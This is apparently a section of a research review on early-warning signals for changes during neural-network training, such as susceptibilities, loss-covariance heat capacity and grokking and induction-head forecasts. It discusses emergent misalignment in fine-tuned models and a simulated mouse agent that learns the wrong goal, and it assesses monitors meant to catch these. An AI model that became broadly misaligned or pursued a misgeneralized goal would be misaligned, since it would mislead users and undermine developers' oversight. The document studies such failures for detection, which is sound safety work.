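Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small models. One was the 3-million-weight language model in which Baker's team later found the induction circuit. The LLC curve rose or fell for a while, levelled off, and then moved again. Hoogland's team treated each plateau as a boundary between stages, then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

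| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position in the text |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | First half of the induction circuit: heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Second half: heads that continue repeated sequences, so that earlier text improves predictions |
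| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The stages were similar in runs with other random seeds. This is reasonable evidence that the LLC follows real development, particularly because the team could draw the stage boundaries without knowing what the model was learning.

The timing is less encouraging for early warning. Hoogland and colleagues write that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour. They located the plateaus afterwards, by smoothing the whole curve and finding where its slope was close to zero. A developer at step 8,500 would have seen only a curve that had levelled off. Plateaus might also give false warnings, since the one at step 17,000 preceded no change that the team could identify.

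During LM2, the heads that would eventually form the induction circuit began to compose, meaning that heads in later layers started reading from the same part of the model's internal state that heads in earlier layers wrote to. This happened before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in where its heads attended. The team detected it with a composition score, which compares the weights of particular heads, and not with the LLC.

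The second model, with about 50,000 weights, learned to infer a linear relationship from examples in its prompt between steps 1,000 and 40,000. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Its LLC fell during this deterioration rather than before it. This is the study's closest example of an unwanted change hidden by good average performance, but testing the model on large inputs would have revealed the problem directly. Hoogland's team suspect that the LLC fell partly because many normalisation weights collapsed to zero, which left the outputs insensitive to many other weights.

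### How susceptibilities change as a circuit forms

The LLC is a single number, so two changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the susceptibilities of individual tokens in the same 3-million-weight language model. They plotted each token's 16 per-head susceptibilities in two dimensions with UMAP, a program designed to keep similar items close together. They also averaged the susceptibilities over eight types of token, such as word endings, numbers and spaces.

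At step 900, the types of token were mixed on the plot. By step 17,500, they had separated into bands, with tokens that continue a repeated sequence on one side and word endings on the other. The separation came from the induction circuit, which tends to raise the probability of repeated sequences while the rest of the model tends to lower it. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the share of the repeated tokens' variance along this direction rose from 2.3% to 6.4%.

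The averages for repeated sequences began to change much earlier. They were small and negative until about step 2,000, then rose slowly, and began rising quickly some time before step 10,000. Most of the improvement in the model's ability to use repetition came during LM4, which began at step 8,500. The slow rise therefore started about 6,500 steps before the main change in ability.

This is the best example of a susceptibility changing before an ability in a language model, but the composition score also began to rise at around step 2,000. That score can be computed directly from the weights without sampling, but one has to know which heads to compare. Susceptibilities for several other types of token also changed rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000, so someone who didn't already know about the induction circuit would have had little reason to treat the slow rise in one curve as important.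 Wang and colleagues set no alarm threshold and measured no false alarm rate, because they aimed to describe development.

They did find one structure they were not looking for. From about step 1,000 the susceptibilities of spacing tokens began to fall, and by step 9,000 a group of these tokens had separated from the rest of the plot. They were mostly spaces that followed other spaces, arranged roughly by how many came before, so the model had apparently learned to count them. This is encouraging for detecting behaviours that nobody has specified in advance, but the team did not measure when the counting began to affect predictions, so it is unknown whether the susceptibilities gave any lead time.

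Four models trained from different seeds showed the same overall arrangement, although the heads that performed each function differed between models. A developer might therefore be able to use earlier runs to learn what normal development looks like, at least at the level of token types.

### An agent that first learns the wrong goal

The second early signal comes from an agent trained by reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Training usually went through three phases. The mouse first moved up or left at random, ignoring what it saw. It then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on a shortest path there. Finally,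 it went to the cheese wherever it was. The second phase resembles a problem that worries alignment researchers, because the mouse has learned the wrong goal but still does well when the cheese is in the corner.

Here the perturbation was a small increase in the probability of one starting position. The team replaced the loss with regret, which is the highest possible expected reward minus the agent's expected reward. For each starting position, they measured how the regret associated with each of six parts of the network responded to this increase.

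In the first phase the mouse behaved the same way everywhere, but the susceptibilities were already much larger for starting positions from which moving up and left could reach the cheese than for the rest. The mouse's behaviour began to reflect this distinction only in the second phase. Much of this early difference in susceptibilities may follow from their definition. If the mouse almost never reaches the cheese from some position, small changes to the weights hardly affect its reward there, so the covariance is close to zero.

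A few positions broke this pattern. They had the cheese right next to the corner, just out of reach of a mouse that only moved up and left. For example, the mouse might start in the left column with the cheese one cell to the right of the corner. Their susceptibilities were about four times as large as those of other unrewarded positions, probably because a small change in behaviour would be enough to reach the cheese. Elliott's team suspected that these positions helped the mouse learn its final strategy, so they removed them from training. As a control, they removed the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner in another set of runs:

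| Positions removed | Runs | Reached the final phase by checkpoint 5,000 | Reached it by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Mirror-image positions | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |
| Positions flagged by susceptibilities | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |

A measurement in the first phase thus identified data that mattered for the change from the second phase to the third. This is the strongest evidence discussed here that susceptibilities contain information about later development. But the result only shows which data influence a transition across many runs. It doesn't predict whether or when a particular run will change.

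The overall size of the susceptibilities gave no such advance information. Their spread was roughly nine times larger in the second phase than in the first, and almost four times larger again at the start of the third. Elliott and colleagues say these increases accompanied the transitions. During the third phase the spread shrank by a factor of about five, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. The LLC also fell, which suggests training was simplifying the network while preserving what it did. An alarm that responded to any large change in susceptibility would have gone off during this period.

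The susceptibilities could also return to normal while an internal difference remained. In runs where the cheese was always placed at random, the network often treated one or two directions of travel differently from the others. Susceptibilities could be used to detect this in 80 of 101 runs early in the third phase, but in only 2 of 97 by the end of training. Yet when the team altered the network's activations to make the mouse turn away from the cheese, the directions flagged earlier were still harder to disrupt. A developer who saw the signal fade could wrongly conclude that the model was again treating all cases alike.

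### Networks trained on physical data

Hitchcock and colleagues tested whether a susceptibility can track one named ability. They trained a transformer to predict the motion of particles in a box, where the hard part is predicting the outcome of collisions. The perturbation gave more weight to states with larger total collision forces, and the observable was the loss when only the attention heads' weights varied.

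Early in training the susceptibility was positive, meaning that more collisions would raise the average loss. It turned negative just as the model's error on colliding particles fell sharply, so it confirmed the change but gave no advance warning. When the team let all the weights vary, the susceptibility stayed flat throughout training, so a monitor that used the whole network would have missed the change.

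The same study includes data with a phase transition in the physics sense. The team filled each cell of a 16 by 16 grid with probability h and kept only grids in which filled cells formed a path from bottom to top. On an infinite grid, such paths appear abruptly once h passes about 0.593. The team trained a model on grids generated with h from 0.35 to 0.6 and saw nothing unusual in the model's susceptibilities near the threshold.

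This negative result is weak evidence. The experiment was not designed to study the threshold, a grid of 256 cells blurs the transition, and the training range stopped just beyond it. The transition also occurs in the data, whereas early warning concerns transitions in the model as it learns, so even a large peak near 0.593 would not have shown that susceptibilities rise before a model's behaviour changes.

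The grid experiment did produce a successful prediction of another kind. The susceptibilities on cells that had to be filled to complete a path suggested that the model would learn about paths more easily from grids with smaller h. When Hitchcock's team retrained the model with more of those grids, it learned faster. The loss and the size of its gradient did not indicate this choice of data as clearly.

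### Retraining on data chosen by susceptibilities

In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet tested susceptibilities mainly by retraining models. If susceptibilities capture what causes an internal structure to form, they should show how to change the data so that the structure forms sooner, later or not at all. To first order, a change dh in the data shifts the observables by χ dh, where χ is a table with one row per observable and one column per training example. Wang and Murfet chose the shift they wanted and solved for the smallest change in the data that would produce it.

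They first applied this to the induction circuit. They measured token susceptibilities in a finished model, picked out the tokens most strongly associated with the circuit, and trained new models in which those tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. They trained four models at each weighting. At zero weight, almost no induction heads formed, and the susceptibilities for repeated sequences were about a tenth of their normal size. At double and quadruple weight, the heads formed sooner and matched repeated sequences more strongly. Models with normal weighting typically developed one induction head and sometimes two, while those with quadruple weighting often developed three.

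This shows that the susceptibilities had identified data that the circuit depends on. But a model is unlikely to learn a circuit for repeated sequences if training doesn't reward it for predicting them, so the result is less surprising than it first seems. Removing repeated sequences by rule might have had much the same effect.

The second experiment is more relevant to unwanted behaviour, because it involved two algorithms that behave identically on the training data. The models had to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly formed. The Nested algorithm checks that every bracket closes properly, while Equal-Count only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The training data left out strings such as "))((", on which the two disagree, so a model could score perfectly with either. When tested on the left-out strings, models that used Nested scored close to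 1, and models that used Equal-Count scored close to 0.

Since both algorithms fit the training data perfectly, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models to find strings that would raise the LLC of one algorithm more than the other's. They then added similar strings to the data and trained 100 new models on each version:

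| Training data | Mean accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more strings that are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets | 0.004 |
| With more strings that have almost equal counts | 0.497 |

The first change worked as predicted. It raised the LLC of Nested, left that of Equal-Count almost unchanged, and led all 100 models to learn Equal-Count. The second change also shifted the models in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet had expected it to do so by raising the LLC of Equal-Count, but it lowered the LLC of both algorithms, and Nested's fell more. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation.

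These effects are large and came from strings that both algorithms classify identically, so they are strong evidence that susceptibilities can show how data affects generalisation. But the measurements came from models that had already finished learning one algorithm or the other. An early-warning test would use a checkpoint from partway through training to predict which algorithm the model will end up with, before its classifications of the left-out strings show it.

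In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues reduced the reward model's bias towards long, formatted answers. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% when the worse answer was the longer or more formatted one, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% when the better answer was. The largest drop in the second group, from 96.3% to 52.2%, was on safety-related questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. The team traced much of this drop to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by experiment. Elliott's team also tried to use susceptibilities to redesign the mouse's training data, but the results were not clear enough to pursue.

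### Does training respond as the posterior does?

Retraining from scratch tests whether a susceptibility points in the right direction, but not whether the value estimated at a checkpoint matches what would happen if training continued from there. Truong (2026) raises this objection in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*. A susceptibility is an average over sampled weights, so there is no independent continuation of training to compare it with.

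Truong measured responses by continuing the training of a one-layer transformer that was learning to add numbers modulo 97. Truong perturbed the training procedure instead of the data, tripling the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights during training, for 200 steps and then restoring it. An unperturbed copy continued from the same checkpoint with the same batches. The response was the difference between the two copies' test losses, on a logarithmic scale, 500 steps after the checkpoint.

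Truong repeated this three times at each of 114 checkpoints, with a different sequence of batches each time. Repeats at the same checkpoint varied little compared with the differences between checkpoints, giving a reliability of 0.934, where 1 would be perfect. Reliability fell when Truong measured the response after more than 500 steps, because random differences between the continuations accumulated. So a checkpoint has a measurable, repeatable response to a change in training, at least over a short period in this small model.

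Truong then tested whether a checkpoint's response could be predicted from the checkpoint alone. Adding fifteen measurements of its weights, activations and gradients to its loss and weight size helped predict how its response differed from the average for its run. But Truong could not use the measurements to identify checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike. They appeared to improve this matching by 16.1%, but the improvement was at least as large in 30% of placebo tests, in which Truong shuffled the added information between runs.

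If the same holds for susceptibilities, a developer could use them to detect changes within a run, but could not safely apply one run's alarm threshold to another. The similarities that Wang's team saw across seeds would then be less useful. However, Truong did not test susceptibilities, and the result covers only one task, one architecture and one perturbation. It also doesn't show whether responses change before an ability appears, because Truong did not use them to predict when the models would learn to add.

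Researchers could check any susceptibility-based monitor against this objection. At a few checkpoints, they could estimate the response to a data shift by sampling, then continue training several times with and without the shift and compare the estimate with the difference between the runs. If the two agree, researchers would be justified in using the sampling estimate, which takes less compute, at the remaining checkpoints.

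### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured susceptibilities throughout a fine-tuning run that produced a misaligned model. Nadaf came closest but measured the response only once, before fine-tuning began. Such an experiment looks feasible with existing models and data.

Following responses across training would need pairs of runs on the same prompts, one with bad answers and one with good answers as a control. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* shows that such controls usually work. Across its 104 benign models, the average shift towards misaligned behaviour was −0.023, so training on good answers typically made the models very slightly better. The one large exception was a model trained on secure code, which makes code a riskier choice.

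Training on medical advice produces strong misalignment in small models, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment is harder to separate from learning the task when the training subject is close to the behaviour being tested. In their medical runs, stopping early could avoid a general loss of truthfulness in only 67% of cases. If the model learns the task and the unwanted behaviour at almost the same time, there is less time for any signal to appear between the two. Researchers would need to save checkpoints every few steps, and perhaps lower the learning rate to spread the change over more checkpoints.

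The observable could be Nadaf's margin between misaligned and aligned answers, measured on questions unrelated to the training data, and the perturbation a small increase in the share of harmful text. The theory of critical slowing down predicts that the margin's response to this perturbation will grow in the bad-advice runs before the margin itself moves, and will not grow in the controls. Both kinds of run would need several seeds, because the onset can vary by a factor of two between seeds.

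A rank-1 adapter would keep the amount of computing manageable, since the sampler would only have to move about 10,000 weights. If each checkpoint takes 100 draws, as Baker estimates, measuring 20 checkpoints would take about as much computing as 2,000 training steps, plus the computing needed to run the probe questions at each draw. Researchers would also have to repeat the measurements with the loss removed from the sampler, as Gordon's team did.

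Researchers tracking responses across training should also record the unperturbed margin, because the internal signal in the particle simulator and the overall size of the mouse's susceptibilities changed only when the behaviour did.

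## Reading warning signs from ordinary training fluctuations

Measuring a response takes either extra training runs or hundreds of sampling steps at each checkpoint. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026), Hennick and Corlouer propose a signal that takes much less compute and needs no added perturbation, because training already disturbs the weights at every step. They record the losses on a fixed set of examples and look for when many of the losses begin to rise and fall together. They reason that a new ability, unlike a memorised answer, affects many examples at once. The loss landscape has to contain a direction that links those examples before training can move along it, so the losses should fluctuate together before the ability works.

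### Building the matrix

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose N probe examples and keep them fixed for the whole run.
2. At regular intervals during training, compute the model's loss on each example.
3. Keep the most recent recordings in a sliding window, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
4. For every pair of examples i and j, compute the covariance of their losses over the window: the average of (ℓᵢ − mean of ℓᵢ)(ℓⱼ − mean of ℓⱼ). These numbers form the loss covariance matrix, a table with N rows and N columns.
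5. Calculate the matrix's eigenvalues.

Each eigenvalue is the variance of one pattern of joint movement. For two losses that each have a variance of 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1 if the losses are unrelated, and 2 and 0 if they always move together. The only step that takes substantial compute is running the model on the probe set at each recording.

An earlier paper, *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025), computed the same covariances as this matrix, but from weights sampled near a finished model. In a small transformer trained on both addition and division modulo 97, the covariances between addition and division examples clustered around zero, while those within each task were much larger. This would be expected if the model used separate weights for the two tasks, and it supports reading shared fluctuations as a sign of a shared mechanism.

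Hennick and Corlouer mostly use the sliding window, but they also define a Gaussian version for the first few steps of training, before a window has filled. It draws random weights from a narrow bell curve around the current ones. For small draws, the covariance of two losses is then the variance of the draws multiplied by the dot product of the two losses' gradients. The curvature of the landscape doesn't appear in that expression, so the Gaussian version can show that examples have become linked but is nearly blind to flattening:

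| Version | Weights it uses | Effect of a flattening landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Windowed | Those that training passes through | Larger covariances, if training has settled |
| Gaussian | Random draws around the checkpoint | Almost none |
| Loss kernel | Draws from the local posterior | Larger covariances, up to a limit set by the sampler's pull |

### Spectral heat capacity and the participation ratio

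Hennick and Corlouer reduce the eigenvalues to two numbers. The first is the variance of the eigenvalues, called the spectral heat capacity because a physical system's heat capacity is proportional to the variance of its energy. The second is the participation ratio, which is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. If some of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio equals the number of nonzero ones. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of a matrix's rank.

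Suppose there are four probe examples. If the eigenvalues are (1, 1, 1, 1), their variance, which is the heat capacity, is 0 and the participation ratio is 4²/4 = 4, so the losses fluctuate in four unrelated ways. If the eigenvalues are (3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the mean is still 1. The squared deviations are 5.76 for the large eigenvalue and 0.64 for each of the others, so the heat capacity is 7.68/4 = 1.92. The participation ratio is 16/11.68, or about 1.37, because one pattern accounts for most of the movement.

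The two numbers are linked by a simple formula:

heat capacity = (mean eigenvalue)² × (N / participation ratio − 1)

The heat capacity therefore rises both when the fluctuations become more coordinated and when they become larger. Doubling the size of every fluctuation quadruples the eigenvalues and multiplies the heat capacity by 16, while the participation ratio stays the same. A higher learning rate could enlarge the fluctuations without changing what the model is learning, so a jump in the heat capacity is hard to interpret without also checking the participation ratio.

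Hennick and Corlouer also interpret the order in which the heat capacity and participation ratio change. If the heat capacity spikes first, they infer that training is passing through a bottleneck and that more directions will become active afterwards. If the participation ratio rises first, they infer that several directions are loosening together and that one will later pull ahead. They propose only the heat capacity as a warning signal and use the participation ratio to describe the transition.

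### What the theorem needs

Hennick and Corlouer prove that the spectral heat capacity rises ahead of a continuous transition. A simplified case with one flattening direction shows why. If the curvature in that direction is k and the noise has strength T, the weight's variance is T/k. Each probe loss changes in proportion to its slope g along that direction, so losses i and j have covariance gᵢgⱼT/k. Together these covariances add one eigenvalue, equal to T/k times the sum of the squared slopes.

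Suppose this adds 0.32 to one of four background eigenvalues of 0.2, giving (0.52, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the addition grows to 3.2 and the eigenvalues become (3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The heat capacity rises a hundredfold, from 0.019 to 1.92, and the participation ratio drops from 3.2 to 1.37, even though the model's average weights haven't changed.

This approach can detect changes in the loss on individual examples that the average loss doesn't show. At a minimum of the training loss, the slopes of the individual examples cancel out, so a small shift in the weights lowers the loss on some examples and raises it on others. The average stays flat, but the changes appear in the covariance matrix.

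The simplified argument assumes that the weights have settled around a minimum and that the noise is constant in strength and small enough for linear approximations. *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals* (Yu, MacLaren and Masuda, 2025) makes similar assumptions for networks near a tipping point. Constant noise is doubtful in training because, as Kühn and Rosenow's review suggested, SGD noise may shrink in proportion to the curvature. T/k would then stay constant and this signal would disappear.

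The window also has to be much longer than the time the weights take to recover from a disturbance. Suppose recovery takes 100 steps and the window covers 200. Because the procedure measures each loss relative to its average over the window, it captures only about 43% of the true variance. If the landscape then flattens tenfold, recovery takes 1,000 steps and the true variance grows tenfold, but the same window captures only about 6% of it. The measured variance therefore grows only 1.5-fold, and the heat capacity roughly doubles instead of growing a hundredfold. A longer window would capture more of the variance, but it would delay detection and include more of the ordinary progress of training.

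It is also unclear which changes in training count as continuous. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested grokking with methods from condensed-matter physics. They trained transformers on addition modulo various primes, with 50 seeds per setting, and varied the fraction of examples used for training. The variation between seeds peaked near a critical fraction of about 0.4, and the peak grew with the prime, as it would at a genuine phase transition. But the type of transition remained uncertain. One set of runs gave weak evidence of a continuous transition, while a denser set with larger primes showed signs of a discontinuous one. The seeds did not split into two groups, however, as they would be expected to in a discontinuous transition. The transition also occurs as the training fraction varies between runs, so identifying its type would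 not show what happens over time within a single run.

### Four transitions that were already known

Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on four transitions they already knew about: those in deep linear networks, the formation of induction heads, grokking and emergent misalignment. They reproduced each transition, located it by direct measurement, and checked where the heat capacity had spiked relative to it. They report that the method gave an early signal in essentially every case without any tuning.

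It is impressive that one formula works in such different models, but the tests don't show how useful the warning would be. Howe (*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, 2026) points out that Hennick and Corlouer report no lead time, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with simpler signals. Howe also criticises earlier work on such indicators in general for lacking negative controls, which are runs where the change never happens.

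The deep linear networks show a mechanism most clearly, and it differs from the flattening described above. According to Hennick and Corlouer, the network first turns towards a new direction, and the probe losses begin to fluctuate together as it turns. The network then amplifies that direction and the loss drops. They compare this to a river valley that is hard to find but easy to follow downhill. The transition is discontinuous, so the signal here depends on the turning stage being detectable before the drop.

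Part of such a signal could come from the drop itself. In the two-layer example from earlier, where a pattern's strength w grows from 0.001 towards 1, the loss falls fastest when w is one third, at time 3.1. With a short window and no noise, the heat capacity would peak at that moment, because all the affected losses are falling together. The network has learned half the pattern by time 3.5 and 90% of it by time 4.6. One could therefore report that the peak came 0.3 or 1.4 time units before the pattern was learned, depending on which threshold counts as learned, even though the loss had already fallen by 56% at the peak. A convincing test has to show that the heat capacity rises before the average probe loss starts to fall.

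The emergent misalignment test is the most relevant of the four and the hardest to interpret. Turner's team had already reported a sharp change in such runs, so someone who knows this can look for a spike near it. A developer watching a new run would have to decide without that knowledge whether each spike was worth acting on.

Without a false-alarm rate from benign runs, we can't tell whether the heat capacity was responding to misalignment or to the training task. The task is a serious possibility because Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned most of the insecure-code task before misalignment appeared. Learning to write a certain kind of code, whether insecure or secure, should make the losses on related examples move together. If the heat capacity behaves like the answer probabilities in Betley's experiments, which moved early on both datasets, it will rise in benign runs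 too.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the last safe checkpoint usually fell between steps 8 and 24, so a window of 20 recordings, one per step, would often not have filled by then. Developers could lower the learning rate to spread the transition over more steps, or use the Gaussian version, which needs only one checkpoint.

The heat capacity would also have to outperform a simpler signal, the size of the gradient. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that the size of the gradient peaked substantially before the model's behaviour changed. Training software already computes the gradient, so tracking its size takes almost no extra computation. This signal may be no more specific to misalignment than the heat capacity, but a team that records both could compare them in the same runs.

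*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports a scored test of a monitor that predicts the misalignment rate from activations. The monitor raises an alarm when its prediction passes 6%, the same threshold that defines onset. In 24 runs where both the predicted and actual rates crossed that threshold, the alarm came early in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and late in four, so the median lead was zero. The heat capacity has no comparable score, so it is not yet known whether it does better.

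### Other reasons for losses to move together

The most basic objection is that one eigenvalue should also come to dominate when a model learns something gradually. Hennick and Corlouer's argument about linked examples doesn't require a sudden change, so a spike in the heat capacity isn't evidence of a phase transition. This matters less for a safety monitor than for the theory, since developers would want to know about a harmful tendency however quickly it formed. But models gradually learn harmless things all the time, and those would trigger the monitor too.

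A steady trend inside the window causes a related problem. Suppose the losses on 100 probe examples fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the window holds 20 recordings. The true participation ratio is 100, but 20 recordings can contain at most 19 separate patterns, and the measured ratio would be about 16. If every loss also falls by 0.01 between recordings, as it might in ordinary training, the measured ratio drops to 2.6 and the heat capacity grows about 40-fold, although the fluctuations are as independent as before.

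Random changes can look coordinated. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that when a point takes random steps in very many dimensions, a single direction accounts for about 60% of the variance along its path and two account for about 80%. Their formula implies a participation ratio of exactly 2.5, even though the steps have no structure. Adding a steady drift makes the leading direction line up with the drift. They studied weights, but the same mathematics would apply to a large set of probe losses that took independent random steps during the window.

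One way to remove the trend is to use the change in each loss between recordings instead of the loss itself. This eliminates both drift and wandering, but also most of the slow fluctuation that critical slowing down produces. In the one-weight well, with readings one time unit apart, the variance grows tenfold as k falls from 1 to 0.1, but the variance of the changes grows only 1.5-fold. Subtracting a straight line from each loss removes less of the fluctuation but leaves any curved trend in place. Comparing the run with a benign one on the same schedule would be safer, because ordinary progress would then appear in both.

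Hennick and Corlouer accept that the choice of probe examples can decide the result, and see this as a problem for any method of this kind. In the simple settings they tested, a fairly small random sample captures most of the variation, but they expect larger models to need deliberately chosen probes. They compare choosing these probes to a problem in quantum chemistry, where a calculation that uses the wrong set of mathematical building blocks can miss a breaking bond entirely.

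A huge random probe set would not solve this, because a short window limits which patterns can be detected from the matrix. With 1,000 independent losses of variance 1 and 50 recordings, chance alone would produce eigenvalues as large as 30. By the standard formulas for random matrices, an additional fluctuation of variance 1 would be distinguishable from this noise if 20 of the examples shared it, but not if only four did.

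Covariances may not be better warning signals than variances. Yu and colleagues compared the two in simulated networks approaching a tipping point, scoring each signal by how far its average shifted near the transition, relative to its random variation. In one four-node chain, the best pair of variances scored 7.77, while the best signal built from three entries of the covariance matrix, including a covariance, scored 6.84. The overall result was the same in larger networks. Yu and colleagues averaged the covariances instead of taking eigenvalues, so the result doesn't rule out the heat capacity as a warning signal. It does suggest using the average variance of the probe losses as an easy baseline.

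### Do other grokking signals predict or coincide?

Researchers have proposed more warning signals for grokking than for any other transition in training, partly because they can reproduce it in small models in minutes. The signals differ greatly in how much an observer can learn from them before the model generalises.

The method most similar to the loss covariance matrix comes from Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They recorded the log-probabilities of the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples and summarised each recording by 19 quantiles. Within a short window, they fitted a linear rule for how the quantiles change from one step to the next. Their signal is the size of the rule's error, which grows when the model stops changing in a simple, regular way.

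They tested it on 17 new runs of modular addition, of which five grokked:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms in other runs | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error passes 5 times its baseline once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Error passes 10 times its baseline in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Error passes 20 times its baseline once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

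The signal ranked the runs well, with a randomly chosen grokking run scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking run about 93% of the time. But the middle rule, which the team had fixed in advance, raised an alarm in half the runs that didn't grok. With so few runs, the median lead could plausibly be anywhere from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another group of seeds, the same rule raised almost no alarms and caught no grokking runs. Training stopped at 6,000 steps, so a few of the false alarms may have come from runs that would have grokked later.

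The same study directly links spontaneous fluctuations to responses, which is rare. When Wang and colleagues disturbed the model with equal amounts of noise at different times, it deviated about three times as far during high-error windows as during low-error ones. Windows with larger total weights did not show the same pattern, so the signal wasn't simply a measure of weight size. Developers could therefore use a passive signal that takes little compute to decide when to run a perturbation experiment that takes more.

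In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) used activations instead of losses. They calculated spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the variance of the activations is spread over different directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In ten runs of modular addition, the entropy began to fall rapidly an average of 1,020 steps before grokking, which came at about step 14,000. Mixing the activations of different examples kept the entropy from collapsing and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. This is better evidence of a causal role than there is for most of these signals.

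They also give a threshold of 0.609, but this is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, so crossing it is more a sign that grokking is happening than an advance warning. Their forecasting formula can come within 20% of the right answer some 12,000 steps ahead. But an observer wouldn't know at the time that the forecast had become accurate, and the 95% interval is about 6,000 steps either way.

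The entropy signal's main weakness is that it doesn't distinguish models that grok from models that don't. Truong and colleagues trained a plain multilayer network, without attention, on a similar task. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but its accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. On a harder task, composing permutations, their rule for detecting a rapid fall in entropy gave advance notice in only five of ten runs.

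Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, came closer to measuring a response. Xu trained two copies of one checkpoint on the same two batches, one step per batch, but in opposite orders, and then measured the gap between the resulting models. The order makes no difference on a perfectly flat or evenly sloping loss landscape. The gap widened before grokking in all 11 runs on a language-command task where Xu could detect its onset, and in all 15 grokking runs on a bracket task. Training changes that widened the gap made grokking come sooner on both tasks, by about 32% and 50%.

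This signal appears consistently, but its timing is less informative. In the slowest runs, it appeared with 90 to 97% of the time to grokking remaining, so it showed that something might happen eventually but not when. Xu fitted a formula for the command task, lead = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18. For any run that groks after about step 39,000, the formula gives a lead longer than the entire time to grokking, so it can't be used to forecast the slow runs. A second signal in the same study, based on how much of the weights' movement lay along one direction, changed before grokking on the bracket task but after it on the command task.

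Some signals only coincide with the change. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) tracked how similar a model's attention heads were, which added about 3% to training time. The similarity rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking and fell to 0.88 afterwards. The measurement helps describe the stages of training, but measuring accuracy on new examples would reveal the same event.

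Howe's experience is a reason for caution about all of these. A spectral signal that required no labels appeared to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead and passed an initial validation. In a preregistered follow-up, however, it raised false alarms in new runs whose structure prevented grokking. It had mostly been detecting an intervention Howe made in some of the runs rather than the approach of generalisation.

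### Forecasting against runs that cannot change

Howe then tested a forecast of induction heads, using controls that earlier work lacked. The forecast relies on a known precursor, the previous-token head, which forms the first half of the induction circuit. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and 15 more that couldn't develop induction heads because they had only one layer or never saw repeated text.

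Across the 30 runs, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor passed its threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs passed it in almost the same order as they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, matched the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Lead time therefore needs to be reported separately, because a signal that detects the change only as it happens can also have a high correlation.

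None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm. Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful in its own right. In this language, the precursor formed in all ten blocked runs, so the alarm was wrong every time. Requiring the model to also show a partial improvement on repeated text at the same checkpoint removed all ten false alarms and still gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all the experiments, the correctly chosen alarm did not go off in any of 33 blocked runs, which puts the true rate of false alarms below about 9% with 95% confidence.

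The lead also depended on training speed. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it, so a forecast of "975 steps from now" would have failed. The precursor did appear at a roughly constant fraction of the way to the ability, about 84%. If it forms at step 5,000, the ability should follow at about step 5,950, with Howe's interval running from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed the interval, as a ratio, before training five new models at a different learning rate, and the ability appeared within it in all five.

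The same kind of control would suit the heat capacity. For emergent misalignment, benign fine-tunes could serve as the blocked runs, and harmless data that greatly changes the model's style or persona would replace the artificial language. Howe's forecast is harder to transfer because it depends on knowing which circuit forms first, and nobody has identified that circuit for most of the abilities that worry developers.

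## Changing prompts or training data and measuring the behaviour

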